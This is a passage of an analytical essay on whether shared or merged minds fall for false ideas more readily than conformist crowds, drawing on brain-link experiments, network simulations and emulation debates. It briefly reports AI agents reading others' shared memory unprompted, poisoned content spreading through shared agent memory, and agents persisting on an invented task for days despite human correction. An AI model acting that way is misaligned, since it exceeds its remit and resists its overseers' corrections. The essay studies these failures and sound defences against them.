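AI agents readily read each other's entries in a shared memory once they see them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes simulated worlds in which four agents had access to the same store of notes but were not told it was shared. In 98% of the worlds where an agent saw another's entry in a list of the store's contents, a read followed. This was true of every model whose agents had the chance, so "the gate was exposure, not disposition". However, the agents were looking for results that their task required, and reading an entry does not mean believing it.

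*Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of memory in AI agents, cites 2024 work by Men and colleagues in which harmful content spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones. This is closer to a direct comparison, and it supports the claim that a shared mind is more fragile, at least for AI agents. However, a group with separate memories is not necessarily conformist.

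A rumour would also spread faster through a common memory. If the number of believers in a town doubles every day, a rumour takes about ten days to get from one person to a thousand, which gives the pharmacist time to hear about it. Members of a joined mind could all encounter the rumour the next time they thought about the tablet. Admitting a new member might be the only slow step, since an exocortex could take months to adapt, and the group could use that time to examine the recruit. Sotala and Valpola also suggest a standard interface that would remove this delay by letting strangers link up immediately.

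### Doubters who can find each other

A shared mind might handle dissent better than a crowd of conformists, who often hide their doubts. Sotala and Valpola expect that in a fully joined mind, any information one member could consciously access would become available to the rest. Doubters would then immediately know about one another, and a belief that people only pretended to hold could hardly last.

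The same openness would expose a doubter to anyone who wanted to silence dissent, and it would not help against a rumour that everybody sincerely believed. A mind with one stream of attention also has no second person to speak up, as the lone ally did in Asch's experiments. It would have to doubt itself, which individual people can do, though not reliably.

### Knowing where a belief came from

BrainNet included a small test of whether people can detect a bad source inside a brain link. The software made one Sender's messages wrong in ten of the sixteen trials. Over the session, the Receivers' decisions followed the reliable Sender's more and more closely but showed no such trend for the other Sender.

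An on-screen prompt told the Receivers whose message was arriving, and they saw the result after every trial. A joined mind might have neither advantage. A memory may carry no sign of whose it was. Sotala and Valpola note that people cannot tell where in the brain a memory is, and expect that having an exocortex do part of one's thinking would not feel like anything in particular. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest that members of a closely linked group might be unable to tell whether an intention was their own or someone else's. If the group found out that a recruit had come from an enemy, it might not know which memories to distrust.

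The unreliable Sender was also wrong too often to be a good model of a malicious one. A clever malicious Sender might be accurate for months and lie only when it mattered. Jiang and colleagues left malicious Senders for later research.

A memory can also fill with errors without an enemy. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent repeatedly read from and wrote to its own memory, which became 99% false. Apart from any errors present at the start, the agent wrote every false record itself, in good faith, based on what it had read.

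This happens because most of the agent's own past records are false. Suppose a mind checks a claim by picking three of its records at random and writing a new one that agrees with most of them. If 60% of the records are false, the new one will be false about 65% of the time, so the false majority tends to grow. Each new record looks like more evidence, although it only repeats the old ones. A cascade among conformists is similar, except that people in a cascade still have their own hunches. A tool that looks for planted material would miss the problem, because none of the false records were planted.

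### Undoing the damage

A shared mind could drop a false idea as quickly as it adopted it. If someone corrects the entry about the tablet, every member who looks it up will find the new version, whereas the town's pharmacist has to persuade people who are copying their neighbours. But somebody first has to suspect that the entry is wrong, and other beliefs may already depend on it. A member who stopped taking the tablet because of the entry may also have concluded that doctors lie, and correcting the entry would leave that conclusion in place.

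Members could also try to separate. In one of Sotala and Valpola's examples, two minds join to promote communism, but after further study one of them decides that communism doesn't work, and they may then want to split. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether joined minds could split, and whether doing so after a certain stage would cause serious damage. Splitting might not remove the rumour, because each mind would probably keep what it had learned while they were joined.

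### What a merged mind would have to beat

Suppose 101 people judge independently whether the tablet is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that a majority is right is the sum, over every number k from 51 to 101, of the chance that exactly k people are right:

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The vote does much better than any one voter because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If the same people merged into a mind with one stream of attention, it would make a single judgement, which would have to be right 98% of the time to do as well as the vote.

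This is a serious argument against merging independent people, but conformists are not independent. When they copy earlier choices, they settle on the right answer just 63% of the time, so a merged mind would have to be right more often than that to improve on them.

| The group before merging | How often it gets the right answer | Who could still object when the group is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 101 independent people who vote | About 98% | Nearly half of them |
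| 101 people who vote, with a correlation of 0.1 between their judgements | About 73% | Roughly 40% of them |
| A long queue of people who copy earlier choices | About 63% | Most have a private hunch that is right, but hardly anyone acts on it |
| Identical copies in the same state | 60% | Nobody |

The figures for correlated voters are approximate because they depend on why the voters' judgements are alike. But in general, the more alike people already are, the less independent judgement they lose by merging, and identical copies lose none.

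Even a loose link may reduce independence. Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, had two or three monkeys move a virtual arm together using signals recorded from their brains. After long training, the monkeys' brain activity became more closely correlated. The system sent no signals into their brains, so the likely cause was the shared task and its rewards. Activity related to movement is very different from judgement, but the result suggests that members of a linked group may not stay independent for long.

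### Why it might be harder to fool

A merged mind could use people's reasons, whereas a vote counts only their conclusions. Suppose one person knows that everyone who fell ill took tablets from the same batch, and another knows the factory recalled that batch because of contamination. Either of them alone might find the rumour plausible. A mind with both memories could work out that the problem was the batch and that the tablet itself was safe, which a vote could not do however many people took part.

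A merged mind could also give more weight to those who know most. If one of three people is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. Following the expert would raise that to 90%. But the merged mind would have to recognise the expert, and BrainNet suggests this is hard to do perfectly. Its groups did much better than their unreliable Senders but worse than their reliable ones.

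Access to reasons could also prevent cascades. If all 101 people put their hunches into a common memory before anyone decided, a mind that counted them would be right about 98% of the time, like the vote. If they stored only their decisions, the memory would reproduce the cascade. The risk of a cascade may therefore depend more on what people store than on how closely their minds are joined.

John Danaher and Steve Petersen, in a defence of the "hivemind society" summarised by Lyreskog and colleagues, argue that sharing goals and experiences would free people from self-serving bias. If so, rumours that set neighbours against each other might lose much of their appeal. Lyreskog and colleagues are not convinced that a collective mind would be impartial. The group as a whole could also be biased in its own favour. Matthews adds that people tend to conform mainly to groups they already identify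 with, which could make a joined mind less open to outsiders.

The merged mind would be safer than the conformists only if it stored evidence as well as conclusions, remembered where the evidence came from, and reasoned about it well. The conformists would be safer if an idea exploited a flaw in the merged mind's reasoning or entered its memory with no record of its source, because some of them would probably not have that flaw and others would not yet have heard the idea.

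The merged mind and the vote would also differ in how easily they could correct their mistakes. If a merged mind were right 98% of the time, it would have about a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in fifty separate judgements. The vote would be wrong just as often, but nearly half the voters would disagree with each mistake and could reopen the question. A wrong cascade is also easy to break, because most people in it still have hunches they have not used. A merged mind that had pooled its evidence properly would already have used all those hunches, so only new evidence could correct it.

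On this reasoning, a well-designed shared mind would probably fall for fewer false ideas than a crowd of conformists, but would fall for them more completely. That makes it more fragile than the crowd against the rare idea that also teaches people to ignore new evidence. A badly designed shared mind, which stored conclusions without their sources, would be worse on both counts.

### Hanson's doubts about shared values

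A shared mind can succeed or fail as a whole only if its members stay alike or stay joined. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that large groups of emulations would manage this. His reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, points out that evolution and human organisations have produced strong shared values mostly on a small scale. Teams are usually more united than nations, and the parts of a brain are usually more united than the members of a species.

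Hanson thinks Shulman treats values as something like a small computer file, which would be easy to store and copy. But it may be impossible to separate values from the rest of a large mind. If its parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and the differences could be hard to find and remove. Hanson also doubts that loyalty tests would help much. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people for loyal teamwork, so increasing loyalty further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

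He objects to resetting because copies of a single version would innovate much less. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to combine in one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that using short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the copies would miss the chance to learn from their tasks. He still expects short-lived copies to do most work, and he expects teams to combine a variety of information sources and styles of thinking.

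Hanson also does not think that cooperation requires shared values. Property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values work together, and emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before those lives began. He grants that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate somewhat more easily, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

Shulman argues that if wages fell to the bare cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computing power. Training methods that worked on only one mind would add to this advantage, because that mind's copies could keep accumulating them. No one can test whether these gains would exceed the disadvantages Hanson describes, because there are no emulations to study.

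Hanson was writing about economics, but his objections also matter for fragility. If values diverge despite the owner's efforts, some members may reject an idea that the rest accept. But if nobody can merge what different copies have learned, a copy that sees through the rumour can't easily pass on that skill. The owner could save that copy's state and restart all the others from it, but they would then lose whatever they had learned themselves.

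The owner also has to decide how often to update the saved state. Frequent updates help keep the copies' knowledge current but give a false idea more chances to become permanent. If the owner never updates the saved state, the copies will face each new fraud with the knowledge they had when it was saved.

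## How can a connected group keep the gains of sharing and still recover from a bad idea?

Gossip can spread the tablet rumour through a town, but it can also spread the pharmacist's correction and news of better treatments. Cutting links between people, or between parts of a shared mind, would therefore hold back true ideas as well as false ones. Researchers have studied when cutting links is worthwhile, using simulated scientists, people solving puzzles and crowds making guesses.

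### Scientists who hear too much

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gave the example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment they favour, so two of them test the new one. Suppose it really is better, but both get a mildly disappointing result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result that a researcher hears about reduces the odds by a third:

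new odds = old odds × (0.4 / 0.6)^(number of disappointing results)

The most hopeful researcher starts out 66% confident in the new treatment. After seeing only their own result, they would still be about 56% confident and would test it again. After hearing their colleague's result as well, they drop to 46% and give up, as do the others. Nobody is then testing the treatment, so no new evidence can restore confidence in it. The chance of two such unfavorable results is 16%. Hedden and Raghavan's patients, who all consulted one medical record, could get stuck in the same way.

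Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers. In some groups, the researchers formed a ring and heard only from the two people beside them, while in others everyone heard from everyone. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Across all possible networks of three to six people, groups settled on the better treatment less often as the share of possible links in use rose. Disappointing results made about four times as many people switch treatments in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group of that size.

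### How hard the question has to be

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor re-ran these simulations with a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) and found that the advantage of sparse links, which they call the Zollman effect, usually vanished. Zollman had made the two treatments extremely hard to tell apart, with success rates of 50% for the old one and 50.1% for the new one. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

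By a rough calculation, a batch of 1,000 trials points to the wrong treatment about 46% of the time at a success rate of 50.1%, but only about 5% of the time at 52.5%. At the higher rate, there are few misleading results for a sparse network to keep from spreading.

Larger groups also needed less protection. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, while the connected group took 20. Few communities would wait a hundred times as long to avoid an error that happens less than 1% of the time, unless the error was disastrous and permanent.

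Rosenstock and colleagues never found the effect reversed in this model, and they mention two experiments with some evidence for something similar in people. They doubt that anyone can tell which real communities the model fits. They also point out that sharing less data is an odd response to a shortage of good data. They would rather a group include some stubborn or exploratory members who keep testing the unpopular option, or set stricter standards for how much evidence is enough.

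The case for sparse links is weaker still if someone is trying to mislead the group. In a 2015 model by Holman and Bruner, which Rosenstock and colleagues describe, biased members try to win the others over, and well-connected groups do better. Presumably a researcher with few contacts, one of them biased, has little other evidence to go on. General distrust has a drawback too, since *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports that groups in similar simulations reached the truth later when members discounted their neighbours' evidence.

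### Copying answers and combining ideas

Zollman's researchers chose between two treatments, but many problems have thousands of possible answers. Scientists often picture these answers as a landscape in which better ones are higher up. Someone who only ever walks uphill may get stuck on a small hill and never find the mountain. In a 2007 simulation by Lazer and Friedman, well-connected groups settled on such hills too early, and groups with slower communication did better in the long run. But in *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people, and the well-connected groups did better.

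The difference may come from how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 people who each looked at three contacts. Sparse networks did better on complex problems when people copied the most successful of the three, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but dense networks did better when people copied the most common answer. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have copied the most common answer, since they were much more likely to adopt an answer if at least two of their three contacts had it.

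In every network Barkoczi and Galesic tried, copying the majority also gave better final results than copying the most successful person. A new answer was usually too rare to be copied at once, so people went on searching for themselves. This favours conformity, but the result depends on a safeguard in the simulation, where people switched only if the copied answer scored higher than their own. People who hear the tablet rumour have no such scores to compare.

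People can also share more than finished answers. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups of 16 in which members had different skills. A member who copied adopted a contact's solution. A member who collaborated kept their own solution and learned what next steps their contacts could see from it. Groups connected in a line did better than fully connected groups when members mostly copied, and worse when they mostly collaborated. On complex problems, groups that only copied found a worse best answer than the same people working alone, although copying raised the average member's result. Akçakır and colleagues recommend collaborating first and copying later. This suggests that members of a shared mind should pool clues and reasons early and adopt one another's conclusions late.

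Experiments with people have so far given mixed results. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) held 16 competitions for data scientists and found that groups with slower communication consistently reached better solutions. Participants adopted only solutions that were better than their own. This resembles copying the most successful person, so the result may fit Barkoczi and Galesic's explanation. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) found that tight clusters of contacts led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories.

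Evidence from workplaces is also mixed. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites an analysis of 37 studies in which teams with denser links did modestly better. Other studies found that a moderate number of links was best, or that the number made no difference.

### Small teams that swap members

In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, groups of six tried to discover three levels of virtual chemical compounds, each building on the last. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs and exchanged members twice. According to the review *Collective minds*, the groups that split up got further.

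The pairs had time to develop different partial solutions, which the exchanges let them combine. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* suggests that something similar happens among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps with occasional contact. They use 32 medicinal plants, but no one person knows them all. The paper also cites modelling in which a moderate number of links worked best, because too many made everyone's solutions alike and too few left nothing to combine.

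These groups were looking for discoveries and did not face a false rumour, but the arrangement could help with both. If one pair goes wrong, the other two are still working separately, and a visitor from one of them may notice the mistake, although a visitor could also be the person who introduces it.

### When talking improves a crowd's guess

In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues put people in groups of twelve, asked them factual questions with numerical answers, and let some see the others' guesses before revising their own. The guesses moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds.

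Whether it does depends on what one measures. For any set of guesses,

(error of the average guess)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance of the guesses

Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110. If they talk and end up at 105, 110 and 115, the average is still 110 and everyone's guess is closer to that average. The typical individual error has fallen sharply, as a re-analysis of Lorenz's data also found. But the guesses no longer include the right answer, and the group looks far more certain than it should. That agreement could easily mislead someone deciding whether to look for more evidence.

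In a 2017 experiment, Becker and colleagues showed that influence can make a group's average guess more accurate. They put people in networks of 40 and showed each person the average guess of their contacts. The group's average improved when everyone had the same number of contacts, because people with better guesses changed them less and so pulled the others towards the truth. When one person had far more contacts than anyone else, the group moved towards that person's guess, whether it was good or bad. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, individuals' forecasts became more accurate but the group's average did not.

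*How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves the general principle that influence helps if the more accurate people have more of it and hurts if they have less.

A dominant member also reduces the number of opinions that count. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, describe a group of n people with one dominant member as

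group's guess = ω × (dominant member's guess) + (1 − ω) × (average of all guesses)

where ω runs from 0, for equal influence, to 1, for a dictator. If the guesses are independent and equally reliable, the group is only as reliable as a smaller group of equals with

effective number = 1 / [ω² + (1 − ω²) / n]

members. When ω is a third, fifty people count as about eight, and a million count as nine.

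However, Almaatouq and colleagues found that a dominant member can help when a few guesses are wildly wrong. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 tablets, 49 people guess 900 and one guesses 100,000. The plain average is about 2,900. If one of the 49 has a third of the influence, the group's guess falls to about 2,200, closer to the true count. In their re-analysis of four experiments with 2,885 people, most questions produced lopsided guesses of this kind, and discussion was more likely to improve the average on those questions. They assumed, but did not directly measure, that discussion always makes influence less equal.

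Their theory covers how often a dominant member improves the group's guess, but when the danger is capture, the size of the failures also matters. In one case out of fifty, the dominant member would be the person who guessed 100,000, and the group's guess would jump to about 35,000. Using the middle guess instead of the average would give 900 no matter who was dominant.

In Zollman's simulations, unequal connections did no harm beyond that caused by the extra links. This seems to conflict with Becker's finding, but Zollman's simulated researchers shared test results, which count the same whoever obtained them, while Becker's participants shared opinions. A shared memory that held only conclusions would therefore act like a dominant member, while one that held the evidence would be closer to Zollman's network.

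### What compartments can and cannot do

Suppose a shared mind divides itself into ten compartments with separate memories, and each has a 5% chance of being captured by a bad idea. If the compartments are independent, the chance that all ten fall is

0.05^10 ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

compared with 5% for an undivided mind. The expected loss is still 5% of the mind, and there is now a 40% chance that at least one compartment falls. As with varied computers, this is a good exchange if the surviving parts can repair the others.

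Now suppose that one of those five percentage points comes from a flaw in every compartment, such as a habit of trusting any memory that feels vivid. The chance that all k compartments fall becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404^k

The risk is 5% with one compartment, 1.16% with two, and 1.00% with ten. The second compartment removes almost all the risk that compartments can remove. After that, finding and fixing the common flaw would reduce the risk far more than adding more compartments.

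Leaks matter too. Suppose there is no common flaw, but each compartment that falls has a one-in-ten chance of bringing down all the others before anyone notices. The chance of total capture is then

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^10 ≈ 4.9%

which is nearly as high as with no compartments at all, and the expected loss has almost doubled, to about 9%. Ten compartments give ten places where a bad idea can get in, so they need links that are much safer than this.

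### Five ways to protect a shared mind

The evidence for protecting a merged mind comes from people, simulations and simpler AI systems.

One way to make the links safer is to delay merging, so that a new memory stays in one compartment for a while before the others receive it. If a false memory takes ten days on average to reveal itself, with the same chance each day, the share that get through a delay of w days is

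e^(−w/10)

That is 90% after one day, 37% after ten and 5% after thirty. Every true discovery has to wait just as long. The group could let urgent corrections skip the wait, but an attacker would then disguise the rumour as a correction, perhaps as a notice recalling the tablet. A delay also doesn't stop a belief that causes no trouble until everyone acts on it. Zollman's simulations and Derex and Boyd's experiment support slower or intermittent sharing, though neither involved merging memories.

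A group could also keep some members outside, with their own memories and sources, so that someone is left to object. But people had to correct the AI Village agents for days before the agents stopped searching for the invented mailing list. An outsider therefore needs some authority, such as the power to stop new entries until the group has re-examined an old one. The group would have to give this power to someone whose mind it can't read and who could misuse it. Outsiders also miss much of what the group learns, and if they are copies of its members, they may believe the same rumour when they hear it.

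Saved earlier states, which Shulman proposed for resetting emulations, protect against damage that the group discovers late, provided some of them predate it. If a mind saves itself every day and keeps the last thirty copies, a false belief that goes unnoticed for forty days will be in all of them. Ten copies aged roughly 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 days would reach back much further, and restoring the newest clean copy would set the mind back by at most about twice the time since the error. The mind would lose everything it had learned in that period, unless it kept records good enough to restore the sound parts. A less drastic use would be to wake an old copy and ask whether it finds the new belief convincing. The copy would have the same weaknesses as the current mind, but it would not have lived with the belief for months.

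Varied reviewers could check memories before they enter the store. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of false entries and wrongly blocks 5% of true ones. With three independent reviewers, any one of whom can block an entry, only 0.8% of false entries get through, but the group also loses about 14% of true ones. If it takes two reviewers to block an entry, the loss of true entries falls to 0.7%, but about 10% of false ones get through. The experiments with mixed AI models suggest choosing reviewers who make different mistakes and having them answer before they confer.

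The group could also let some members keep testing ideas that the rest have rejected. This prevents the outcome in Zollman's example, where nobody was left using the better treatment. Suppose 100 clinics each treat 1,000 patients per round, and five of them keep using an unpopular treatment that is in fact one percentage point worse. About 50 of the 100,000 patients in each round will fail to recover because of it. After two rounds, the five clinics will have results from 10,000 patients, enough for a one-point difference to be twice the typical chance error. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend this approach, and they describe simulations by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which full connection became an advantage once members explored enough. On easier problems it made little difference.

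| Protection | What it guards against | Main cost | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed merging | A false memory reaching everyone before it shows its faults | Discoveries and corrections arrive late | Zollman's simulations, and Derex and Boyd's experiment with people |
| Members kept outside | Nobody being left to object | Outsiders know less and need some authority | The AI Village case; Hedden and Raghavan's simulations and proof for separate records |
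| Saved earlier states | Damage discovered late | Loss of recent learning, and storage | Shulman's proposal for emulations |
| Varied reviewers | False entries that one reviewer would miss | Slower entry and some true memories lost | Experiments on AI models, with mixed results |
| Protected dissent | Giving up a good idea too soon | Some effort goes into bad ideas | Simulations described by Rosenstock and colleagues; Asch's experiments on allies |

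The warning that protected AI agents from self-spreading ideas would be easier to adopt than any of these measures, but it may not work against a false memory, which can spread without an instruction to pass it on.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that stubbornness, imperfect communication and sparse links all help in the same way, by keeping different solutions under consideration while a group decides. The variety has to be temporary, because a group that never agrees can't act on what it has learned. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that arrangements that preserve variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

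Combining these measures may therefore make things worse. In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman found that limiting information and giving researchers extreme starting beliefs each helped, but that together they made disagreement last too long and left the group worse off than either did alone. A shared mind that delayed every merger and filled its compartments with stubborn members might be very hard to convince of a false rumour, but nearly as hard to correct if it already believed one.
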